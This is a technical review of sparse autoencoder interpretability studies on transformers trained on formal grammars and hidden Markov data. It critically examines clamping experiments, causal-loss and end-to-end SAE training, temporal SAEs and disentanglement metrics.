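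*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes these two solutions for continuous concepts in general. A small group of dictionary entries can span the whole shape, or many latents can tile it, each covering a limited region. The paper found that SAEs tend to mix the two, which it calls dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that the outcome on synthetic shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips, depended on how many directions the SAE used for each reconstruction. In real networks, Goodfire's researchers observed dilution. For example, one latent responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a curve representing temperature.

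A model may store bracket depth along a straight line. If so, a half-space can match a threshold, such as a depth of 11 or more, but can't isolate depth 5.

### An SAE trained on hidden Markov data

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) appears to report the only test so far of SAEs on a transformer trained on HMM data. The data combined five independent processes: three versions of mess3 and two Bloch walks, whose hidden states are positions in a continuous space. At each step, a single token from a vocabulary of 432 encoded the outputs of all five.

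A similar experiment suggests that the model would represent the processes separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, also combined three mess3 processes with two Bloch walks. A joint representation of all five would need 242 dimensions, while separate representations need two per process, or 10 in total. Their trained transformer's activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, and linear regression accurately recovered the geometry of each process.

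Levinson trained top-k SAEs with 256 latents on a three-layer transformer. Individual latents tiled the three mess3 triangles. One was active near the top corner of all three, and another near their bottom corners, so neither belonged to a single process. Levinson then grouped latents whose dictionary entries lay in similar low-dimensional subspaces and used each group to predict the beliefs. The best setting produced one group for each of the five processes and a sixth that Levinson classed as noise. The groups explained 89%, 72% and 31% of the variance in the mess3 beliefs and 55% and 58% for the Bloch walks, an average of 61%.

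These results come from the best of many settings, so they are probably optimistic. They still show that an SAE can retain part of a belief that no single latent represents. A search for one latent per hidden state, like Menon and colleagues' search for one latent per grammar variable, would have missed most of this structure.

Grouping latents can also mislead, because a group can resemble a triangle merely by covering different parts of some variable. Levinson tests for this by checking whether position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single latent in the group. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, 5 of 13 candidate groups passed this test, either near the triangle's corners or in its interior. None of three random groups passed according to the reported figures, although a caption says one did.

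The test is weaker than it looks because the position in the triangle depends on every latent in the group, so it could easily outperform any single latent even if the latents only tile a variable. A regression on all the group's latents would be a fairer comparison. For a model trained on an HMM, comparing the position with the true belief avoids the problem.

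## Whether matching latents drive the model's output

A latent or group of latents can closely track a grammar variable without influencing the next token. Menon and colleagues tested for influence by changing latents while the model generated strings.

A variable is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. A latent is causally relevant to the output if changing only that latent changes the output. Correlation and decodability concern only the activations, while causal relevance also depends on how later blocks use them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property for its main task.

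The arithmetic of an SAE shows why the two can come apart. Changing a latent from z to c moves the reconstruction by (c − z)d, where d is the latent's dictionary entry. For a small change, an output F, such as the log-probability of a noun, changes by about

(c − z) × (∇F · d)

The gradient ∇F measures how fast F changes as the activation vector moves in each direction. The correlation between z and a grammar variable involves neither d nor ∇F, so a latent can be active on exactly the right tokens even if its dictionary entry has no effect on the second block's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) draws the same distinction for large language models, and adds that the gradient gives only a local estimate, which researchers should check against real interventions.

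### The clamping procedure

Clamping means setting a latent to a fixed value during the model's run. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Find the latent's largest absolute value, v_max, over 1,280 strings.
2. Run the first block and encode the vector at each token with the SAE.
3. Set the chosen latent to the clamp value at every token and leave the other latents as they are.
4. Decode the result, pass it to the second block in place of the original vector, and sample the next token.
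5. Continue until the string ends, then repeat for each of 11 equally spaced clamp values from −v_max to v_max.

Menon and colleagues include negative values in case a latent works in the opposite direction to their explanation. But ReLU sets inactive latents to zero and never produces a negative value, so the five negative values among the 11 shift the activation vector in a way the SAE never would.

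### Clamping the Expr latent

For Expr, they clamped the latent that is active when exactly one more expression is needed. They used only three values and gave the model an unfinished string to complete. If the latent controlled the count, a high value should make the model stop after one more expression even when the string needs several, and a low value should make it add too many or stop at once. These effects could also be reversed.

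| Arities of the prompt's ten tokens | Needed | Generated at −v_max | Generated at 0 | Generated at v_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0, 2, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The model generated the required number every time, and Menon and colleagues conclude that the latent is "only correlational". But there are only 12 results. If each entry is one completion, even a model with a 22% error rate would get all 12 right about one time in 20.

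The test is also weaker because the chosen latent tracks a distinction that doesn't affect the next token, although it could matter one token later. If a digit comes next, the expression is complete, and the second block could detect this by combining the digit with attention to the previous token. The "last token" latent would be a better target if it marks the point where the counter reaches 0. Clamping it high should then end strings early, and clamping it to zero should stop them from ending, but Menon and colleagues do not report this test.

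Clamping every token at once also makes effects through attention harder to find. For each token, attention compares a query vector with a key vector from every token so far, then applies softmax to the resulting scores. A clamped latent contributes the same amount to every key, so it shifts all the scores for a given query equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 5, 4 and 3. Clamping to v_max therefore has roughly the same effect through the keys as clamping to 0. Both remove the latent's differences between tokens, and neither makes one particular token look as if a single expression were missing. The clamp value can still have an effect through the query and through the information that attention copies.

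### Clamping the part-of-speech latents

In the English grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective. If the adjective latent controls this rule, clamping it to a high value at every token should produce far more nouns and many ungrammatical sentences. Menon and colleagues generated sentences from scratch at all 11 clamp values and plotted the share of each part of speech and the share of grammatical sentences. None of these shares changed visibly. They say the latents for other parts of speech had no effect either, but give no numbers for them.

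They report no clamping result for Dyck-2, so they tested at most five of the ten matches they list: the Expr latent for one missing expression and the four English latents. Their broader claim that latents rarely have a causal effect is based on Expr and English.

A Dyck-2 test would have been informative because Friedman and colleagues' Dyck models appeared to use depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. If the Dyck-2 model works similarly, clamping the latent for depths of 11 or more would make deep and shallow brackets harder for it to distinguish, so it should close more brackets with the wrong type.

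### Why an unchanged output is ambiguous

During clamping, the second block receives only the SAE's reconstruction, so all the information it uses comes through the latents. Menon and colleagues selected SAEs that preserve the model's ability to generate valid strings, and clamping the adjective latent did not visibly reduce that ability. The model must still have put nouns after adjectives, even though the adjective latent had the same value on every token. The other latents must therefore have carried enough information to identify adjectives.

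In a grammar where each word has only one part of speech, a set of latents for individual words or small groups of words would identify adjectives just as well as a latent for the whole category. The SAE in question allows up to 128 active latents per token, which leaves plenty of room for such duplicates. The Expr SAE allows only 16, which leaves less room, but the same argument applies. The model still stopped in the right place with one latent fixed, so the other latents must have been enough.

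So the model does use the part-of-speech information. It is unclear whether the second block does not use the adjective latent's dictionary entry or uses it together with other latents that make it unnecessary. Menon and colleagues' phrase "only correlational" fits only the first possibility.

A latent could contribute to the output even if removing it has no visible effect. Suppose the probability of a noun is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score starts at −10 and ten latents, all active on every adjective, each add 2. The score is then +10 after an adjective and −10 after an adverb, where a noun is not allowed. Removing one latent lowers the score after an adjective to +8, which still gives a noun a probability above 0.999.

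| Clamp | Probability of a noun after an adjective | Probability of a noun after an adverb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| One latent at 0 | 0.9997 | 0.00005 |
| One latent at its maximum | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| All ten at 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| All ten at their maximum | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

The model uses all ten latents equally, but nobody would notice the effect of one in a plot of generated sentences. The effect would be visible in the score, because clamping one latent shifts it by exactly 2. Generated text is therefore a poor measure of a latent's effect, and the probabilities behind the text would be a better one.

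The clamping result rules out a simpler form of redundancy. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a component C that switches on if either A or B is on. Switching off A has no effect while B is on, but switching on A when both are off turns on C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as removing them. Clamping the adjective latent to v_max activates it on every word that is not an adjective. A noun must follow an adjective, so the model can predict the noun from the current word alone, and the effect would not have to pass through attention. The share of nouns should therefore have risen if this latent were sufficient by itself.

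The positive clamp values are therefore better evidence for Menon and colleagues' reading than the zero value is. The additive arrangement in the table is still possible, though, and Mueller thinks additive effects are generally more common in neural networks than true redundancy. These SAEs also did not normalise their dictionary entries, so the latent's entry may be so short that even the largest activation barely moves the vector. Comparing the length of v_max × d with that of a typical activation vector would show whether this is the case.

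*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) interprets a similar result differently. The study multiplied each of the ten most active latents in a time-series forecasting transformer by five. The forecasts moved by only about 0.031 on average and by 0.061 at most. The paper suggests that the model may spread its computation across many latents and tolerate changes to any one of them.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) provides direct evidence that SAE latents can overlap in what they write. It describes pairs of latents that have nearly the same dictionary entry but are active on different inputs. Such pairs wouldn't explain the adjective result, because a duplicate could replace this latent on adjectives only if it were active on the same words.

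Later parts of a network can also compensate for a change. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one attention layer in a language model made another increase its effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains such cases differently; in its account, the opposing components are already active in the intact model. In Menon and colleagues' models, only one block follows the SAE, so compensation is a less likely explanation than duplicate latents.

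### Clamping groups of latents

The most direct follow-up is to clamp together all the latents that carry information about adjectives. If clamping the group changes the output but clamping each latent alone doesn't, the information is spread among them. Menon and colleagues clamped groups only in SAEs they trained with an extra loss term to encourage causal effects.

Choosing the group of latents is difficult because each one may correlate only weakly with the category. If ten equally common adjectives make up a tenth of all tokens, a latent that is active on just one of them has a correlation of about 0.3 with the adjective category. A cutoff of 0.9 would exclude it, even though ten such latents, one for each adjective, would together identify every adjective perfectly. With 1,024 latents, there are also too many possible groups to test them all. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which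 adds one component at a time. The experiment would also need to compare the chosen group with random groups that move the activation vector equally far, because any large enough change will damage the output.

### Removing a direction

One can also bypass the SAE. If w is a direction of length 1 that a probe uses to detect a variable, then

h′ = h − (w · h)w

removes that direction from the activation vector h. Removing a random direction provides the control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds a further check, which is to put the information back and see whether performance recovers.

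*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) showed that probes can decode depth in models of Shuffle-Dyck, where brackets of different types may cross. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed a depth direction from a one-layer model with six bracket types. The share of strings that the model predicted correctly throughout fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

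Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on ordinary Dyck languages with 20 or more bracket types. They measured how often the models chose the right closing bracket at least ten positions after its partner. A probe's depth estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the depth direction had almost no effect. Blocking attention from each closing position to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection.

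The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different outputs. In Shuffle-Dyck, a closing bracket is valid whenever the depth for its type is above 0, so the final vector has to contain whether each depth is above 0. Sharma and colleagues measured the *type* of the closing bracket, which depth does not determine. They also trained their depth probe on the output of the last block and appear to have removed the direction there, after attention had already found the matching bracket. This test would not detect any use of depth earlier in the model.

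They did find signs of an earlier use. When they removed the directions their probes had identified from the queries and keys of the second layer, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a starting value near 1. They interpret this as evidence that the directions help route attention. But they removed 8 to 32 dimensions at a time and report no control with random directions for this test, so part of the drop may come from the size of the change.

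A test on Dyck-2 should remove the depth direction between the blocks, where the SAE operates, and measure both whether the model picks the right bracket type and whether it ends the string at the right point. For English, removing a single direction may not be enough, since the second block could still compute the part of speech from the individual word.

### Swapping activations between strings

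An interchange intervention replaces part of the model's activations on one input with the values they take on another. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used it to compare SAE latents with individual neurons and found the latents no better. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) favors such swaps over replacing values with zeros or averages, which can move a model too far from the activations it normally produces. A swap can also change only one token, which avoids the problem with clamping every token at once.

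"Dogs chase old" and "dogs chase them" would make a good pair of test strings because a noun must follow the first and cannot follow the second. The strings differ only in the last word, so replacing the whole last vector of the second string with that of the first would reproduce the first string's prediction exactly. The resulting change in the log-odds of a noun would serve as a reference for the largest effect to expect. One could then swap only the adjective latent, then larger and larger groups of latents, and measure how much of that change each swap produces.

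If the adjective latent contributes nothing, even as part of a group, then the second block does not use its dictionary entry and Menon and colleagues are right about it. If it contributes a tenth of the change and nine other latents contribute the rest, then it is causally relevant and the clamping test was too coarse to detect its effect.

A Dyck-2 swap would have to include earlier tokens, because the SAE operates between the blocks, where the bracket type has not yet reached the closing position. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model chose the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring the vector at the closing position had essentially no effect when done before the second layer's attention, but corrected every prediction when done after it.

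## Training autoencoders to find latents with causal effects

Menon and colleagues attribute the clamping results to the training objective. An ordinary SAE's loss does not depend on how the latents affect the model's output, so there is little reason to expect single latents to control that output. They therefore added a loss term that involves the output and trained new SAEs on the same grammars.

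### Weak supervision

The idea comes from work on images. In the earlier example of a shape's width and height, an autoencoder given single pictures can't distinguish the true variables from a rotated version of them. Pairs of related pictures can help. Suppose width and height go from (1, 1) in one frame of a video to (2, 1) in the next. Only the width changes, but both rotated variables change, from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, 0.71). A training objective that favours few changes between frames would pick the true variables.

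This method is called weak supervision: nobody has to label the data, because the second frame provides some of the information a label would. Menon and colleagues take it from two 2020 papers, one by Locatello and colleagues and one by Klindt and colleagues, which used correlations over time in video. Menon and colleagues argue that tokens in the same string share underlying factors much as neighbouring frames do, so one can pair tokens too.

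Their pairs differ from video frames because each token is paired with the token in the same string that has the nearest latent vector, wherever it stands. They chose this rule to keep the changes small, but it ignores word order and makes the pairs depend on the SAE they are supposed to supervise. In "old dogs chase them quickly", every word has a different part of speech, so every pair joins two categories. In a long sentence with several adjectives, an adjective's partner would usually be another adjective, and the pair would provide little information about what distinguishes adjectives from other words.

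### The causal loss

Let l₁ and l₂ be the latent vectors of a token and its partner. Let g be everything that follows the encoder: the SAE's decoder, the second block and the matrix that produces a score for each possible next token. Training draws a weight w at random between 0 and 1 and computes two sets of scores:

A = g(w l₁ + (1 − w) l₂)

B = w g(l₁) + (1 − w) g(l₂)

The causal loss is the mean squared difference between the output at a mixture of the two latent vectors and the same mixture of the two outputs. The total loss adds this term, multiplied by a constant β, to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms.

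A simple example has one latent and one output score. The latent takes the values 0 and 2, and w = 0.5.

| g(l) | Outputs at 0 and 2 | A, the output at latent 1 | B, the mixed outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l² | 0 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3l | 0 and 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The loss is zero whenever the output changes linearly between the two latents. It therefore rewards linearity, which is less than the name "causal loss" suggests. In the last row, the loss is zero even though the latent has no effect on the output. Menon and colleagues had a good reason not to reward large effects directly, since an SAE could then score well by producing large, arbitrary ones. But as a result, only the reconstruction term pushes the latents to have any effect.

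The loss also mixes whole latent vectors, whereas clamping changes only one latent. If fifteen latents contributed equally to the push towards nouns, the output could be perfectly linear even though no single latent had much influence.

### What changed

In the English grammar, the new SAEs had latents that matched adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Menon and colleagues used the grammar's rules to predict that clamping the adjective latent to a high value should produce more nouns, the verb latent fewer verbs, and the adverb latent more adverbs and conjunctions. Clamping changed the generated text as predicted in all three cases, whereas clamping the ordinary SAEs' latents had produced no visible change.

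The predicted rise in nouns is a more demanding test than the predicted fall in the share of verbs, which many kinds of damage to the model could cause.

The share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the mix of words moved far from normal. Menon and colleagues link this to the difficulty of separating correlated variables, and to reports that interventions on larger language models make their text less coherent. A simpler cause is that they clamp the latent at every token. If the adjective latent works, a noun becomes likely after every word, including after another noun, where the grammar forbids it, so even a correctly labelled latent would make the sentence ungrammatical. Clamping the latent at one token would be a fairer test. After a verb, for example, a noun is allowed but not required, so a successful intervention would leave the sentence grammatical.

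Ordinary SAEs had produced a latent for English conjunctions and several interpretable latents for Dyck-2 and Expr. With the causal loss, Menon and colleagues found no interpretable latents for Dyck-2 or Expr, and the latents they list for English don't include one for conjunctions.

### Whether the comparison is fair

For adjectives, the main comparison is between clamping one latent in a new SAE and clamping one in an ordinary SAE. The new SAEs had several latents for each part of speech, and in further tests Menon and colleagues clamped random subsets of them, all to the same value.

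| Part of speech | Latents found | Latents clamped together |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 15 | 15, 8, 4 or 2 |
| Verbs | 5 | 5, 4, 3 or 2 |
| Adverbs | 13 | 13, 7, 4 or 2 |

The evidence for verbs and adverbs comes from clamping groups of latents, while the ordinary SAEs were tested one latent at a time. If information about verbs is spread over several latents in both kinds of SAE, clamping a group might have worked in the ordinary ones too. Raising 15 latents from zero to the same value also moves the activation vector further than raising one, about 3.9 times as far if their dictionary entries have equal length and are perpendicular, and up to 15 times as far if the entries point the same way. The experiment has no control with random groups of latents that move the vector equally far.

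The paper does not give the value of β or the sparsity setting of the new SAEs, so something other than the causal loss may account for part of the difference. It also lacks a control experiment that would take little compute, which is to train each SAE twice from the same random seed, once with the chosen β and once with β = 0, and clamp groups of the same size in both.

### Why only some parts of speech

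Menon and colleagues explain the pattern of successes by the reward for linearity. If x is the vector that enters the second block, the block's output, leaving out normalisation, is

x + attn(x) + MLP(x + attn(x))

The MLP applies a linear map, then GeLU (a smooth variant of ReLU), then another linear map. Attention is further from linear, because the token vectors determine both the attention weights and the information those weights combine. The causal loss should therefore favour dictionary entries that influence the MLP and discourage those that influence attention.

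What can follow an adjective, verb or adverb doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. But what can follow a noun or pronoun depends on whether it is in the subject or an object, and what can follow a conjunction depends on whether it joins noun phrases or verb phrases. The model needs attention to determine these roles. The explanation picks out exactly the right three of six categories. There are 20 ways to choose three, so this is some evidence for it, although Menon and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing the result. They extend it to Dyck-2 and Expr, where the model needs attention to keep track of a stack or a counter.

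The claim about successors is strictly true only of adjectives. For verbs and adverbs, the set of tokens that can follow is fixed, but their probabilities are not. If we ignore objects and adverbs, a conjunction is more likely after the second verb in a list than after the first, for the same reason as with joined nouns. A model would need attention after verbs too to match these probabilities exactly.

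The explanation also omits the most linear path. The first term in the formula, x, goes straight to the output without passing through either component. A pure preference for linearity should favour that path over the MLP.

### The measurement that should settle it

To check the explanation, Menon and colleagues clamped one adjective latent to its maximum and traced how the change reached the output. They applied the change to one part of the second block at a time and compared the predicted probabilities with those of two complete runs, one unclamped and one clamped. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q, this is

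KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

| Where the change enters | Divergence from the unclamped run | Divergence from the clamped run |
|---|---|---|
| x, straight to the output | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attention's output, straight to the output | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
| The MLP's output | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| The MLP's output, with the change reaching it only through attention | 1.44 | 0.04 |
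| The MLP's output, with the change reaching it only through x | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

The first three rows show that nearly all of the effect leaves the block through the MLP. The last two rows divide that effect by whether the change reaches the MLP through attention or through x. If the latent bypasses attention, as the explanation requires, the change through attention should do nothing and the change through x should reproduce the clamped run, but the printed numbers show the reverse.

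The October 2024 version by Menon and colleagues has the same figures as the February 2025 revision, and both describe the results as expected. Most likely, the labels of the two rows were swapped. But the printed labels could be right. With the latent clamped at every token, attention copies the same shift from whichever tokens it attends to, and the MLP could respond to that shift. In that case, this adjective latent would work through attention, and the explanation of why Dyck-2 and Expr produced nothing would lose its main support. Rerunning the published code would show whether the labels were swapped.

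The table contains the best evidence that a *single* latent can have a large effect, whichever way the labels are assigned. The first two rows are almost identical to the unclamped run and differ from the clamped one by about 1.4. If the logarithms are natural, the two runs' probabilities differ by a factor of about four on (geometric) average. Menon and colleagues give no such figure for an ordinary SAE. One would be useful, because a latent could affect probabilities even when a plot of generated sentences looks flat.

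### Training on the model's output

A more direct approach is to make the model's output the training target. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) dropped the reconstruction term. They replaced the original vector with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the frozen model, and trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the original ones, plus an L1 penalty.

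In the earlier two-dimensional Dyck-2 example, one coordinate was large but useless, and the other was small but indicated which bracket must close. An SAE trained on reconstruction keeps the large coordinate if it can keep only one, whereas an end-to-end SAE keeps the small one.

The SAE could match the model's output through computations the model doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues found signs of this, since the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Their second version therefore also penalises reconstruction errors in the later layers. The table compares three SAEs on the sixth layer of GPT-2 small that raise the model's next-token loss by similar amounts.

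| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new versions needed far fewer active latents than an ordinary SAE, and the second also kept activations in later layers close to the originals. An ordinary SAE evidently uses much of its capacity to represent variation that hardly affects the prediction. The new versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Braun and colleagues also report that the purely end-to-end latents were not robust across random seeds, so a target based on the output does not by itself determine which dictionary is learned.

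The extra computation may be avoidable. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains on reconstruction first and adds the KL term only in a short final phase. In each batch, the KL term is scaled to equal the reconstruction error, so an error of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.05 give a multiplier of 4. This improved results slightly more than full end-to-end training did.

End-to-end training has the same weakness as the causal loss. It optimizes the combined effect of the latents, so several latents can share a function that none of them controls alone. A strict limit on active latents would discourage this, because duplicates count toward the limit, but a limit as loose as k = 128 would not.

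Menon and colleagues cite this work but do not train an end-to-end SAE on their grammars. Expr would make a good test because the next token has the same distribution at every counter value above 0. The latent for one missing expression should therefore appear in an end-to-end SAE only if the second block uses that information to recognise the end of the expression.

### Using the order of the tokens

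Later researchers returned to the analogy with video and treated tokens as a sequence in time. An ordinary SAE ignores this order, so shuffling the activation vectors in a dataset would not change its loss. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains in terms of probability that summing a separate sparsity penalty for each token amounts to assuming that the latents at different positions are independent. Lubana also co-wrote the formal-language study.

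The assumption fits text poorly. In the language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. The number of dimensions the vectors occupied also grew along the passage, which is a problem for an SAE that uses the same k at every position.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the latents for slowly changing information and train them with a contrastive loss. This loss is low if a token's slow latents resemble those of the previous token more than those of tokens from other passages. Take a batch with two passages and similarities of 0.9 to the token's own predecessor and 0.1 to the other passage's token. The loss for this token is

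−log(e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1)) ≈ 0.37

If both similarities were 0.9, the loss would be 0.69, so keeping the slow latents constant across all text would not minimise it. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues replaced this loss with a plain penalty on changes between neighbours. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for classifying a question's subject and by 10 points for identifying which question a token came from.

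On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, about the same as the SAEs without the contrastive loss, and its latents carried much more information about subject matter. They were also better for steering across 30 latents, with a better balance between producing the intended content and staying coherent, as judged by a language model. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is because steering usually keeps a latent active over a whole passage, which is normal for a latent trained to change slowly. This is relevant to clamping in the English grammar, where an adjective latent is normally active on one word at a time because a noun must follow. Keeping it active throughout a sentence puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary text.

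By the same reasoning, slow latents would probably have little to represent in these grammars, because the strings have no topic. Depth in Dyck-2 is the most promising candidate for a slow latent to track, because it changes by only 1 per token. In English, a slow latent might track whether the verb has appeared, which would help the model distinguish subject nouns from object nouns.

Lubana and colleagues separate slow from fast information in a different way. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each activation vector, then applies an ordinary SAE to the remainder. Only the remainder has to be sparse. They tested it on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where *man* looks like a noun but is a verb. The predicted part linked the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary SAE latents grouped them according to the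 misleading one. The English grammar can't produce this ambiguity because each of its words has only one part of speech. The test compares representations, so it does not show that either part controls what the model writes.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that both methods fix in advance which latents or components carry the slow information, and instead lets training choose a timescale for each latent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on chunks of text, with temporal SAEs among its token-level baselines. Learned timescales would be easy to check on a grammar, where one can calculate how long each variable keeps its value. A latent for adjectives should have a timescale of one token, and a latent for depths of 11 or more should have a much longer one.

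## Selective steering tested with grammar-generated English sentences

A latent is most useful for steering if it changes one property of a text without changing the others. Menon and colleagues' English grammar can't test this well because its only labelled property is the part of speech. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar whose sentences vary in four properties at once, then measured how much steering one property affected the others. Lubana is a co-author of both studies.

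### Grammar labels for a pretrained model

The grammar is a PCFG whose phrase symbols carry labels. A subject labelled "news, positive" can become "the successful team", and one labelled "fantasy, negative" can become "the evil sorcerer". Every sentence therefore has a known value for each concept.

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | negative, neutral, positive |
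| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

The grammar generated more than 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past-tense, negative and fantasy-themed.

Mueller and colleagues ran these sentences through two existing models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained SAEs on the activations. Menon and colleagues' models were trained only on strings from their grammars, so the rules covered everything the models could learn. Pythia and Gemma, however, learned about science and the past tense from ordinary text. The new grammar gives the correct label for each sentence, but not the way the model divides up the subject. If a model represents medicine and physics separately, for example, two accurate latents would each match only part of "science".

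Some of the grammar's phrases also combine concepts. "The evil sorcerer" signals both fantasy and negative sentiment, so a latent for that phrase could be faithful to the model and still match both concepts.

The study compares ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, top-k SAEs with k = 128, SpaDE and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs). An SSAE takes the difference between two sentences' activation vectors and is trained to represent it as changes in a few concepts. The comparison also includes linear probes trained on the labels and public SAEs that other researchers trained on ordinary text.

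### Scoring a concept that several latents share

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single latents match the values of each concept, such as "past". For each value, one finds the latent that correlates most strongly with it on the training sentences, then measures that latent's correlation with the value on the test sentences. The MCC averages these test correlations within each concept and then across concepts.

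If several latents share a concept, the MCC is low even if together they identify the concept perfectly. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended a set of scores that can detect this. One trains a probe to predict every concept from all the latents and records each latent's share in each prediction, R_ij for latent i and concept j. The shares for each concept add up to 1. With K concepts and L latents, the first two scores are

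disentanglement: D_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_K p_ij, where p_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

completeness: C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij

D_i is 1 if latent i helps predict only one concept, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. C_j is 1 if a single latent predicts concept j, and 0 if all latents contribute equally. The overall D gives more weight to latents with larger shares, while the overall C is a plain average. Mueller and colleagues compute informativeness as the probe's accuracy. Explicitness is high if a very simple probe does as well as a complicated one.

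Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense, and half of those are short. Latent 1 equals 1 on short past-tense sentences, and latent 2 equals 1 on long past-tense sentences. Latent 3 equals 1 on passive sentences, and latent 4 is never active.

| Latent | Share in predicting tense | Share in predicting voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Disentanglement is 1 because no latent encodes both concepts. Completeness is 1 for voice but 0.5 for tense, an average of 0.75. Informativeness is 1 because the sum of latents 1 and 2 gives the tense exactly. But each of these latents has a correlation of only 0.58 with tense, so the MCC is (0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.79.

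### One concept per latent, many latents per concept

Linear probes had much higher MCCs than the SAEs, and Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance. As in the example, disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, while completeness was low. Most latents responded to one concept, but each concept was spread across many latents.

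To estimate how many latents carry the information, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of them. For most SAEs, the improvement slowed at about ten latents, though more may carry some of the information. With ReLU SAEs, the probes were still improving at 50.

The ReLU results need some caution because these SAEs were barely sparse, with about 45% of their latents active on Pythia and half on Gemma. The top-k SAEs were much sparser, with less than 3% of latents active, but explained only 78% of the variance on Gemma.

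High informativeness and explicitness are also weak evidence in favour of SAEs. As Eastwood and colleagues note, a representation that mixes all the concepts linearly can allow perfect linear prediction and still have a disentanglement of 0. Mueller and colleagues' probes were already almost perfectly accurate on the original activation vectors, so an SAE has to improve on them by separating the concepts.

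The disentanglement score can be too high when there are many latents. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores on artificial representations whose quality they knew. When a representation mixed the true variables linearly, its disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as variables to about 0.80 with ten times as many. Mueller and colleagues' SAEs have more than ten latents for each of the grammar's 11 values, so their high scores may be partly inflated. The size of the effect is unknown because Joshi and colleagues did not test categorical variables.

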